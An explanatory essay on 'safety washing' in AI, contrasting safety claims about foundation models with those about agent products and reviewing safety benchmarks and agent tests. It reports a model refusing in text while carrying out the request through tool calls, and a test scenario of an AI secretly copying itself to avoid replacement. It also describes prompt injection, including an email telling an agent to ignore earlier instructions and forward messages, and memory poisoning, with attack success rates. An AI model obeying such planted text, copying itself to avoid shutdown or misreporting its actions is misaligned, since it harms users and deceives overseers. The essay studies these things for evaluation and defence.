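# Safety washing in AI: safety claims about foundation models and the products built on them

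## Foundation models, products and the safety claims made about them

Safety washing means leading people to believe that something is safer, or better assessed, than the evidence shows. Whether a statement about AI does this depends on what the statement is about, and "an AI" is usually several things. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, such as those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, that a company trains once and many products then use. A product, which is what a person or business runs, combines a model with instructions, tools, data, permissions and an interface. If the model in a product plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human input, the product is an agent. For example, an agent can buy a train ticket for its user instead of only looking up train times, as a chatbot would.

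The boundary between the two is loose. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no agreed definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, uses working thresholds instead of choosing a definition, including the ability to make at least three tool calls unaided and to change things on a computer as well as read them.

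Suppose a firm of twelve people sells a shopping and email assistant. The firm rents the underlying model from a large laboratory, paying by use, and trains none of its own. The assistant reads a customer's mail, finds products, places orders and writes to sellers about late parcels. The firm advertises it on its website as "built on a safety-tested model". One customer is a design studio, whose office manager has connected the assistant to the studio's shared mailbox and company card.

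### The layers of an agent

The model is the trained component that turns text into more text. It can also output a structured request for an action, such as emailing a complaint about a parcel to a given recipient, but it cannot carry out the action on its own.

System instructions are text that the product builder writes and the model receives along with every customer message. They set a role and some limits in ordinary language, such as "help with shopping", "be polite to sellers" and "ask before spending more than £50".

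The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that feeds it inputs, runs its tool calls, stores its memory and determines when it stops. Engineers often call this the harness, but usage varies even within Anthropic, the laboratory that trains the Claude models. Its *Agent Harness Design* (2026) applies "harness" to all the software scaffolding around a model, while its *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) applies the term only to the instructions and guardrails.

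What the scaffold does is easiest to see one turn at a time. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, a paper that introduces a safety test for office agents, write an agentic system as

$$S = (M, H, E),$$

where $M$ is the model, $H$ the harness and $E$ the environment on which the agent acts. At turn $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$. The scaffold turns that state and the history so far into an observation $o_t$ and passes it to the model. The model returns text and perhaps an action request $a_t$. The scaffold checks whether the request is valid and permitted, then runs it or blocks it. If the action runs, the environment may move to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the loop starts again. For the late parcel, the scaffold passes on the seller's last email, the model returns a request to send a reply, the scaffold checks the request and sends the message, and the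 seller now has an email that the studio cannot take back.

Tools are the functions the agent uses to interact with anything outside itself. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, sorts them into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something. The agent needs a retrieval tool to search the studio's mail and an execution tool to check out. A tool that operates a whole computer and browser does both, and IMDA notes that an agent with such a tool can take any action a person could take with the same machine.

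The same survey classifies memory as absent, limited to one session, or persistent across sessions. The shopping assistant has persistent memory, so it still holds the studio's delivery address and anything else it stored from an email in March.

Permissions determine which tools the agent can use, on which data, and whether it can only read that data or also write to it. In some of its products, Anthropic lets users choose for each action whether to always allow it, require approval or block it. If a firm only writes "never delete email" into the system instructions, the agent can still delete email and the firm relies on the model to comply, whereas if the firm withholds delete access, the deletion fails whatever the model outputs. IMDA recommends using permissions rather than instructions where there is a choice.

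Safeguards are the remaining protections: filters that check text or actions, screens where a human approves a step, and logs that show afterwards what happened. IMDA suggests human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments. The shopping assistant is designed to do the last two.

The last layer is where the agent is used, meaning whose accounts it can reach and what depends on them. Anthropic points out that the same agent has different data access and stakes on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone. The studio's mailbox contains client contracts, while a retired customer's might contain bank statements and hospital letters.

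### Who controls each layer

Three roles recur. The model developer trains the foundation model, the product builder turns it into a product, and the deployer configures the product and puts it to use. In the invented case these are the laboratory, the twelve-person firm and the design studio. IMDA adds separate roles for companies that supply platforms and tools and for the end users who come after the deployer, and it notes that one organisation can hold several roles. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives a real example, in which the financial services company Block built an agent on Claude that lets its non-technical staff query company data in plain language. Anthropic is the model developer, and Block is both product builder and deployer.

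| Layer | One company builds everything | A product builder rents the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company | The laboratory; the builder only chooses which model to rent |
| System instructions | The company | The builder, sometimes with additions from the deployer |
| Scaffold | The company | The builder |
| Tools | The company chooses them; outsiders run many of the services behind them | The builder chooses them; outsiders run many of the services behind them |
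| Memory | The company designs it; the deployer's use fills it | The builder designs it; the deployer's use fills it |
| Permissions | The company sets the options; the deployer chooses among them | The builder sets the options; the deployer chooses among them |
| Safeguards | Mostly the company | The laboratory for those inside the model and its service; the builder and deployer for the rest |
| Setting of use | The deployer | The deployer |

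Real products fall between the two columns. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is close to the first. Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI controls the model and the scaffold, and hosts the virtual computer in which the agent works. Breeze, from the business software company HubSpot, is closer to the second. It runs only on OpenAI's models, HubSpot supplies the orchestration, and business customers build their own agents by filling in templates and deciding which actions need approval. HubSpot cannot foresee everything these customers will use Breeze for, and they have no way to inspect the model. No company in either column, including OpenAI, has much control over the outside services that an agent's tools use, such as websites.

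### Five levels of autonomy

Two agents with identical layers can still differ in how much they leave to the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the role that remains for the user. To show that the level is a design choice, they keep the model, tools, environment and request fixed and vary only the interaction. Their running example is a research report on the economics of generative AI. The same exercise works for the studio's office manager, who wants to replace a broken desk lamp:

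- L1, the user as operator. She runs the search herself. The assistant suggests search terms or summarises reviews, and takes no step that she has not requested or approved.
- L2, the user as collaborator. They draft a plan together and divide it. The assistant compares prices while she measures the desk, and she can edit its work or take over at any point.
- L3, the user as consultant. The assistant leads and consults her on preferences, such as brass or black. She can pause it and ask for changes, but she may have no way to take over the work directly.
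- L4, the user as approver. The assistant chooses the lamp and fills the basket. It contacts her only when it cannot proceed, needs a password or needs her to sign off the payment.
- L5, the user as observer. The assistant orders the lamp. She can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other means of intervening.

The terms "consultant" and "collaborator" can cause confusion because Feng and colleagues use them for the user, while Morris and colleagues used them for the AI in an older scale, and in the opposite order. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent criteria, sets the two scales side by side.

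A high level of autonomy also does not mean that an agent can do a lot. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It may run all day without supervision, and so have high autonomy, yet be able to do almost nothing. The shopping assistant would be similar if it could only read and sort mail overnight. If it instead had the company card but checked with the office manager at every step, it would have low autonomy but could do much more.

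A single product can also span several levels. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent at L2 to L4, with user approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. They place Comet, a browser with a built-in agent made by the search company Perplexity, at L4 to L5. HubSpot's Breeze is at L1 to L3 while a customer is designing an agent, and at L5 once that agent runs on automatic triggers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, also adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

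An agent's level of autonomy is harder to measure than to define. Feng and colleagues propose to start the agent alone on a set of tasks and add user help round by round until its success rate passes a threshold. The kind of help it needed then determines the level. This seems to make the level depend on capability, which they had carefully separated from autonomy. An agent designed to consult the user and one that consults the user because it cannot finish the job could both be rated L3.

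### Terms from safety testing

A model-level evaluation tests the model alone, usually through questions and answers. For example, a laboratory might send its model a thousand harmful requests and grade the replies. A product-level evaluation tests the product as configured for use, with its tools, permissions and safeguards. To test a shopping assistant, testers would give it a dummy mailbox and payment card, assign it tasks, and check what it sent and bought.

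A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request. For example, the assistant might decline the office manager's request to pose as a client's bank and email the client for a password. Careful testers also count refusals of harmless requests, since a system that declined everything would look safe but be useless. Bisconti and colleagues did this and found five refusals in 1,020 harmless cases.

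In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. Anthropic gives an example that also fits the shopping assistant. An agent is searching a user's inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger's address. The attacker needs only the user's email address, not a password.

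The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that produce the unwanted behaviour. If testers send the shopping assistant 200 emails of that kind and it forwards messages in response to 30 of them, the rate is 30/200, or 15%. The figure is per attempt, and attackers can try again. If each email succeeded or failed independently, the probability that at least one of ten would succeed is $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80%.

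The definitions of an attempt and a success vary from test to test. In *Boiling the Frog*, each attack is a conversation in which a simulated employee asks an agent for a series of harmless edits to office files and later adds a risky request. The attack succeeds only if a file ends up in a state that the testers had defined beforehand as unsafe. The agent's wording does not affect the result, even if it sounds cautious. Across nine models, Bisconti and colleagues measured an overall success rate of 44.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%.

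### The forms of a safety claim

A safety claim is a statement, or an impression that a company creates, that a model, product or company is safe in some respect. Such claims take several forms, which differ in what they are about.

A company safety framework describes how a developer plans to manage risks as it builds more capable models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are two well-known examples. The claims in a framework are about the company's own conduct, much of it in the future. A framework can commit a company to run a test, but the result has to come from another source.

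Developers usually publish test results in a system card, a report on testing, risks and safeguards. Each card covers the foundation model or product that the developer tested for it. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent, for example, includes evaluations of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), hallucinations and cyber capabilities.

A test score applies even more narrowly, to one version of a model in one scaffold, on one set of tasks, under one counting rule. The 20.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 applies to that model in an isolated office workspace with three tools (list a folder, read a file, write a file). The test did not cover shopping or email.

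Security certificates and audit reports, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2, concern how an organisation manages its AI or protects its customers' data.

A slogan is about whatever its words refer to. "Built on a safety-tested model" refers to the laboratory's model and adds that the firm's assistant uses it. It names no test, date or tester. If the laboratory did test its model, the slogan is true, but it describes only the first of the assistant's eight layers.

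## What safety washing means

### From greenwashing to safety washing

The term "safety washing" follows the pattern of "greenwashing", the practice of making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. Obradovich, Powers and colleagues, in *Beware corporate ‘machinewashing’ of AI*, date greenwashing to the late 1960s and early 1970s, when fossil fuel companies and other polluters came under criticism and launched large advertising campaigns that portrayed them as friends of the earth. The biologist Jay Westerveld coined the word in 1986 for hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake and also saved on laundry. Reusing a towel does save water, so the request wasn't false, but it may have misled guests about the hotels' motives and about how much else they did for the environment.

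Researchers still define greenwashing in different ways (Koch and Denner, 2025), but they share the general idea of a gap between "green talk and green walk", a phrase from Walker and Wan.

Technology policy acquired its own version in 2018. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge that May. Wagner objected that governments and companies were offering ethics as a soft alternative to regulation. He describes a panel at which a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for a data protection scandal at the company, in which health records of 1.6 million people were transferred without a legal basis.

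Wagner proposes six minimum conditions for separating serious ethical commitments from thin ones. An organisation should involve outsiders early, accept independent oversight, explain its decisions, and justify a stable list of standards. It should also not use ethics to replace legal rights, and should state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. All six conditions concern how an organisation makes and keeps commitments, so a company could meet all of them without testing the assistant it sells.

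In 2019, Obradovich and colleagues proposed the term "machinewashing" for publicity campaigns in which technology companies respond to public fears about AI with an appearance of change that nobody can verify. In some ways AI lends itself to this more than pollution does, because a weakness in an AI product is harder to see than an oil spill, and a software update can change the product after the company has published its claim.

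Criticism of washing can go too far, however. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that technology companies were increasingly using ethics as a façade. She also describes an opposite error, "ethics bashing", in which critics equate ethics with company ethics boards and self-regulation schemes and then dismiss moral philosophy along with them. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, thinks most people now know the term "ethics-washing", and he argues that criticism of AI can itself obscure our own responsibility for the values AI systems embody.

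By 2023, people on online forums about AI risk were applying the term "safety-washing" to false impressions of a company's priorities as well as its products. A company could create such an impression by choosing whichever idea of safety suited it, by saying "safety" when it meant that its chatbot was inoffensive, or by showing off a safety team that had little power.

They expected safety washing to cause four kinds of harm. The first is confusion. If "safety-tested" can mean either a check for rude language or a month of attacks by professionals, the phrase no longer helps buyers choose. The second is accidental harm, because people who care about safety may work for, fund or buy from a company they would avoid if they knew more. The third is false security. The office manager at the design studio might turn off payment approvals because she believes someone has already checked the assistant.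 The fourth is weaker incentives. A firm that can win customers' trust with a slogan has less reason to pay for tests, and a rival that did pay for them gains less.

### Three meanings of the term

People now use "safety washing" for at least three different things, which call for different evidence.

A company may overstate its commitment to safety. For example, it may announce that safety comes first and publish its principles while giving its safety staff few resources and no say over releases. The claim can be checked against the company's budgets, staffing and past decisions. Good test results would not be enough to confirm it, since a careless company can happen to produce a model that tests well.

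A company or researcher may also present a gain in capability as a gain in safety. For example, a developer may announce progress on safety after a new model answers more questions correctly, including some from a test with "truth" or "ethics" in its name. To assess that claim, one would want to know whether its score on that test rose by more than the model's general improvement would predict.

Finally, a company may use evidence about one part of a product to support a safety claim about the whole. In the invented case, the laboratory did test its model, but the twelve-person firm uses those tests to promote an assistant with a mailbox, a payment card and a memory, which the laboratory has never examined. Leon Staufer, who led the AI Agent Index, describes this pattern in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026). He says many developers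 "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying language model, while disclosing little or nothing about the agents built on it. Comparing what the testers examined with what the customer gets can expose this kind of safety washing.

In the Index, Staufer and colleagues found that only four of 30 agents had their own system card, while developers published capability results more readily. They take this difference to suggest "a weaker form" of safety washing, in which companies keep their safety frameworks general and disclose only selected parts of the evidence that outsiders would need to assess risk.

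The charge is weaker because it doesn't require a company to have said anything false. A developer publishes a true account of its principles or its model, and readers themselves draw the mistaken conclusion about the agent. The evidence for the charge is also indirect, which weakens it further. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with developers. They use "None found" when they found nothing public and "None" when they confirmed an absence. A developer marked "None found" may have tested its agent thoroughly and not published the results.

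But an omission can harm a customer as much as a lie. If the assistant forwards the studio's client contracts to a stranger, the studio suffers the same harm whether the firm lied or left something out. Staufer and colleagues also recognise that companies could misuse the Index this way, citing it selectively to make inadequate safety measures look legitimate.

### Capability gains presented as safety gains

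The most detailed study of this second meaning is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), though its figures describe models that developers have since replaced. It examined whether safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models, measured anything beyond general capability.

They were concerned with differential safety progress, meaning improvements in a system's safety that are out of proportion to its other improvements. In ordinary computing, a faster program is fairly easy to distinguish from a more secure one. In AI, the two kinds of improvement are intertwined. A more capable model is less likely to cause accidents, but a criminal could also do more harm with it.

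Ren and colleagues first gave each model a single capability score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (questions from many academic subjects). They put these results in a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the first principal component, $PC_1$, which is the direction in which the models differ most. The capability score of model $i$ is

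$$\text{Capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i.$$

This is a weighted sum of the model's 12 rescaled results, with the weights chosen to spread the models as far apart as possible. The first component captured 70.8% of the variance in the results, so one number summarised most of the differences between the models. Among the models with listed scores, the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat has the lowest, −7.56, and Mixtral 8x22B Instruct has the highest, 4.85.

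Next, they compared the capability scores with the models' results on each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. For this they used Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. If no models tie, the formula for $n$ models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on safety. Only the third and fourth models differ, by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 2 and

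$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9,$$

or 90%. Someone who knew only the capability ranking could guess the safety ranking almost perfectly. A developer could probably also climb the safety ranking by training a larger model, without doing any safety work.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admissions tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 40% low. The table shows some of their results for chat models.

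| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, with a language model as judge | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between two anonymous models | 62.1% |
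| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loan approvals | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoidance of stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resistance to jailbreaks that an algorithm generates | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoidance of harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

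MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena were common measures of "alignment", in the sense of how well a model's answers match human preferences. Both are well above the 40% line. Ren and colleagues judged that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

The negative figures mean that more capable models did worse. For instance, they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Developers could not improve these scores just by making a model more capable, so the scores leave little room for this kind of safety washing. They are also evidence against the idea that more capable AI is safer in every way.

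ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise the right thing to do, while MACHIAVELLI tests what it tends to do. Their scores correlated with capability in opposite directions. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of ethical knowledge may generally rise with capability, but they warn against assuming this of any benchmark without measuring it.

They also show how a respectable metric can reward capability by accident. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, on which lower is better. The score is the sum of two parts:

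$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big],$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence and $p_c$ is the share of answers it gets right at that level of confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. Imagine one model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both have perfect calibration, so the first part is zero for both. The second part is 0.24 for one and 0.09 for the other, so the more accurate model gets a much better Brier score. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. A metric based on the first part alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

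Ren and colleagues give a real example of developers misusing a score. BBQ, a test of bias, includes questions with enough context to settle the answer, for comparison with its ambiguous questions. Results on the questions with enough context had a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind, among others, reported them as a safety metric. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake and do not allege deception.

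A benchmark can correlate strongly with capability and still measure something relevant to safety. If a more capable assistant misunderstands fewer instructions, its users are safer, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues largely accept this, but argue that researchers should concentrate on problems that making models larger will not solve. Their results are therefore good reason to doubt that a higher score reflects special effort on safety, but much weaker reason to doubt that the model became safer in that one respect. A low correlation also proves little, as they acknowledge, because a benchmark that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero.

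Correlations between capability and safety scores also do not show what causes them. Companies that can afford to train the most capable models can probably afford the most safety work, which could by itself make the two rankings agree. Ren and colleagues partly address this by also testing base models, which have not yet had the additional training that turns a model into a chatbot. Much safety training happens at that later stage, yet the base models' capability scores still had correlations of 69.7% with TruthfulQA and 64.2% with MT-Bench.

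The sample is also small, at 26 models. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 40% runs from roughly 0% to 70%, even treating the models as independent, though several belong to the same families. The 40% cutoff is therefore a convention. Discrim-Eval is below it at 33.2%, and AdvGLUE++, a test with deliberately altered text, is above it at 45.8%, but 26 models are too few to establish a real difference between the two.

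The figures may also have changed since 2024. Ren and colleagues advise developers to recheck benchmarks as training methods change, and they think some older robustness tests measured something distinct from capability in earlier models but not in later ones. Newer tests of agents, such as *Boiling the Frog*, would need the same check.

Results on a safety benchmark could mislead the buyer of an agent even if the benchmark had no relation to capability. GCG, for example, tests whether a chat model resists jailbreaks, but doesn't give the model access to a mailbox or payment card. A laboratory could report a real improvement on GCG without safety washing in Ren and colleagues' sense, and the firm could still misuse the result to vouch for its shopping assistant.

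### A test for any safety claim

Four questions help to decide whether a particular claim is safety washing, whichever of the three meanings is at issue:

1. What does the company literally claim?
2. What would a reasonable reader infer?
3. What does the evidence cover?
4. If the inference goes beyond the evidence, has the company corrected it where the reader would notice?

The twelve-person firm's slogan, "built on a safety-tested model", literally refers only to the model, and it may be true. But the office manager has no particular reason to know the difference between a model and an agent, so she is likely to infer that someone has checked whether the assistant is safe to connect to a mailbox and a company card.

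If the laboratory tested how its model responded to harmful requests, the results would be some evidence about whether the assistant would help a user write a threatening letter. The tests would not cover the firm's instructions, tools or permissions, or what the assistant does when an email contains hidden instructions. The firm mentions none of this on its website, so the slogan is safety washing even though it is true.

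Small changes in what the firm publishes would change the result:

| What the firm publishes | What the office manager would probably infer | What the evidence covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our assistant is safety-tested" | Someone tested the assistant | The model | False claim |
| "Built on a safety-tested model" | Someone checked the assistant | The model | True but misleading |
| The same slogan, followed by "We have not tested the assistant against malicious emails" | The assistant may be vulnerable to such emails | The model | Gap corrected |
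| "We sent the assistant 200 malicious emails and it obeyed 30" | Some malicious emails will succeed | The assistant, against those emails | Accurate claim |
| Nothing about safety | Nothing in particular | The model | No safety claim |

The evidence is the same in every row except the fourth. The rows differ in whether the firm's words lead the office manager to believe more than the evidence supports. The position of a correction also matters, because she would see a sentence next to the slogan but probably not one deep in the terms of service.

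People will disagree most about the second question. A security engineer would notice that the slogan refers only to the model and would ask about the rest. But it seems fair to judge a claim by how its intended audience, here small businesses and private customers, would understand it. In a disputed case, one could show the page to some of them and ask what they think the company has tested.

The same questions apply to the other two meanings. Suppose a developer calls a new model its "most truthful yet" because it scores higher on TruthfulQA. Readers may infer that the developer's work on honesty made the model more truthful, but the score may have risen only because the model is more capable. The developer could correct that impression by publishing the benchmark's correlation with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend for new safety evaluations. If a company instead claims that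 "safety comes first", the relevant evidence is what it did when safety conflicted with a launch date.

### Intent and the cost of an accusation

Many definitions of greenwashing require an intention to mislead. Seele and Gatti (2017), in *Greenwashing Revisited*, argue that these definitions overemphasise intention and do not account for unjust allegations. In their view, greenwashing also depends on an outsider accusing an organisation of presenting a misleading green message. They distinguish greenwashing from "false greenwashing", "potential greenwashing" and no greenwashing. Presumably, false greenwashing is an accusation made when the message is not misleading, and potential greenwashing is a misleading message that has not yet drawn an accusation.

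This protects companies from unfair critics, but it suits AI products less well, because outsiders may have no way to examine how the twelve-person firm built its assistant. The firm could use a misleading slogan for years, and it would still count only as "potential" washing because nobody knew enough to complain.

Ren and colleagues do not require intent either. They write that people can exploit the vagueness of "AI safety" to present capability gains as safety gains, "intentionally or not". The causes they identify include public relations, pressure on researchers to describe their work in terms that appeal to funders, and a tendency to treat research as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. Some people who respond to these pressures may sincerely believe what they say.

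It seems best to decide first whether a claim misleads, and then to ask what the company knew. The shopping assistant's slogan could have come about in at least three ways. The founders may have misread the laboratory's system card and believed that its tests covered malicious emails, which would be an honest error. They may have known that nobody had tested the assistant and thought a true statement about the model was enough, which would be partial disclosure. Or they may have run their own test, seen the assistant obey 30 malicious emails out of 200, and kept the slogan, which would be deception. The office manager reads the same words and faces the same risk in each case, but the founders deserve very different degrees of blame. Their response to a correction is also evidence, because an honest firm can change the page the same day it learns of its mistake.

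A common objection to the label is that it punishes companies for disclosing anything. If a firm publishes a partial account of its testing, critics can point to everything missing from it, whereas a rival that publishes nothing gives them nothing to criticise. A cautious company might conclude that silence is safer. Bietti's warning about ethics bashing also applies, because readers who hear the accusation often enough may come to dismiss all published safety work as publicity, including the tests they would need to choose a safer product.

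The four questions answer part of this objection. They measure the gap between what readers infer and what the evidence covers, so a company can pass without complete evidence. In the table, the firm that admits it has not tested its assistant passes by adding one sentence. The silent rival is not safety washing, because it made no claim, but critics can still fault it for withholding information and should ask it the same questions about its testing.

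The objection still has some force. A firm that publishes a result of 30 out of 200 gives journalists and competitors an unflattering number, while an untested rival may look better because it has no number to report. Judged by the four questions, the first firm would not be safety washing, but customers could still choose the second.

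## How safety changes when a model is built into an agent

### Whether safety is a property of a model

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, safety does not belong to a model or pass to whatever someone builds on it. A customer who trusts the phrase "built on a safety-tested model" assumes that it does.

They argue that a model usually lacks the context that makes a request harmful. In phishing, for example, a criminal emails people to trick them into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click. The harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model that wrote the email never sees. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, including legitimate marketing ones. Similarly, a propagandist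 can create disinformation by asking a model for accurate summaries of news stories and adding misleading context afterwards.

Even if developers eventually fix jailbreaks, this kind of misuse would remain possible because the user breaks no restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse placed outside the model, in email scanners, lists of malicious web addresses and account monitoring. An analyst reviewing an account may have hundreds of requests as evidence, while the model has to accept or refuse each one as it arrives.

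They limit the claim mainly to misuse, in which they include cheating on homework. They think the argument also applies, less strongly, to many accidents, biased outputs and prompt injections, but they don't analyse those cases in full. They accept that a few harms should be addressed in the model itself. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to produce them, and reproducing memorised copyrighted text is a similar case. They also think it makes sense to study models on their own to find out how often the models give wrong answers, for example about elections.

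In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) agreed with some of their points and disagreed with others. He argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting of use, and he finds blanket statements in either direction unhelpful. By that reasoning, developers would address a risk in the model whenever they can do so with acceptable tradeoffs, even if the model cannot tell good requests from bad ones.

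A correction to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay shows how close the two positions are. They had listed intimate images made without consent as another exception. A reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person consented, so it can refuse these images only by refusing all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that this fits their rule, but they called the blanket refusal a worthwhile trade-off that developers can try to enforce in the model. O'Keefe could say the same. Much of the practical disagreement is about how much is lost when a model refuses too often, and that loss is small for intimate images and very large for emails.

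Others have tried to deal with the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking who the user is or which institution they belong to. Systems that guess the context from the request are easy to fool, because the user can invent it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead change how the model is trained. They note that training a model either to comply or to refuse makes it brittle when the user's intent is unclear, and that it can often answer a question about biology or cybersecurity safely at a general level. They therefore focus training on whether the output is safe.

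The argument so far is mostly about users with bad intentions. The office manager at the design studio, who has none, wants to know whether the assistant will order the wrong lamp or send a client's contract to a stranger. Narayanan and Kapoor claim less about such failures. An agent may even have more context than a chatbot, because it can read the studio's mail, although outsiders wrote much of that mail. She therefore can't judge from the argument of principle how far to trust the laboratory's tests. That depends on how the model's behaviour changes inside a scaffold, which researchers can measure.

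### What changes between a question and a task

Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do, or which of several actions is right. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, point out that treating the answers as evidence about real use assumes that they carry over to an agent built on the model, and that behaviour in one situation carries over to others. Psychologists face the same problem with personality questionnaires, which are valid only if people who describe themselves as outgoing also behave that way.

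Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt the assumption about agents, but they call it an open empirical question. They criticize only tests of a model's tendencies, not tests of its capabilities, such as whether it could explain how to make a weapon.

To see what might change, suppose the office manager asks the shopping assistant to sort out a late parcel.

A model in an agent receives much messier input than a model answering a test question. A tester might describe a seller who wants confidential client details and ask the model whether it would send them. In the studio's mailbox, the scaffold passes on a long email thread, a delivery note and the firm's instructions, and the model has to pick out the facts that matter. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the contrast with an AI whose company is about to replace it. In the questionnaire version, they state this plainly and ask whether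 the AI would secretly copy itself. The agent version contains messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email that mentions tomorrow's update, with no question at the end.

When a model is built into an agent, its output changes from words to actions. A questionnaire usually offers a few fixed answers, whereas an agent can email a seller, cancel an order or buy a replacement. A model's text can also contradict its actions, so a tester who reads only the text may record a refusal when the model has carried out the request. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on personal agents, cites work by Cartagena and Teixeira in which a model refused a request in its text while carrying it out through tool calls.

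An agent's task also takes many steps. In *Boiling the Frog*, the test of office agents in which a simulated employee eventually makes a risky request, Bisconti and colleagues found that agents complied more often when that request came between the third and tenth turns than when it opened the conversation. GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model from OpenAI, complied with 23.1% of the risky requests overall but with 72% in the conversations that built up most slowly. Several turns of legitimate work may make a risky edit look routine. However, the early and late requests came from different scenarios, which may explain some of the difference.

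In prompt injection, the attack is placed in material the agent reads, and the user is innocent, whereas the attacker in a chat test is usually the person typing. Wei and colleagues found that such attacks succeeded, on average, 69.4% of the time through skill files (working instructions for the agent), 60.5% through emails from trusted senders and 38.4% through web pages. A test that gives the model only a user's messages cannot measure these rates.

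Memory can delay the harm from an attack. Bisconti and colleagues describe earlier research in which attackers planted false entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base and so influenced what it did later. If the assistant stored a false delivery address from an email in March, it might send a lamp there in June, when nothing in the mailbox looks suspicious. Testers would miss this if they started every test with an empty memory. *Boiling the Frog* gives each conversation a fresh workspace, so it does not cover attacks planted in one session that take effect in a later one.

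Finally, the product builder adds instructions, and their wording alone can change a model's results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 300 questions from BBQ, the test of bias, and 300 from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The models answered the questions directly and through three chains of prompts, each of which made the same four calls to the model. The chains differed only in their instructions, which ranged from a minimal version to an aggressive one that told the model to look for bias or misconceptions.

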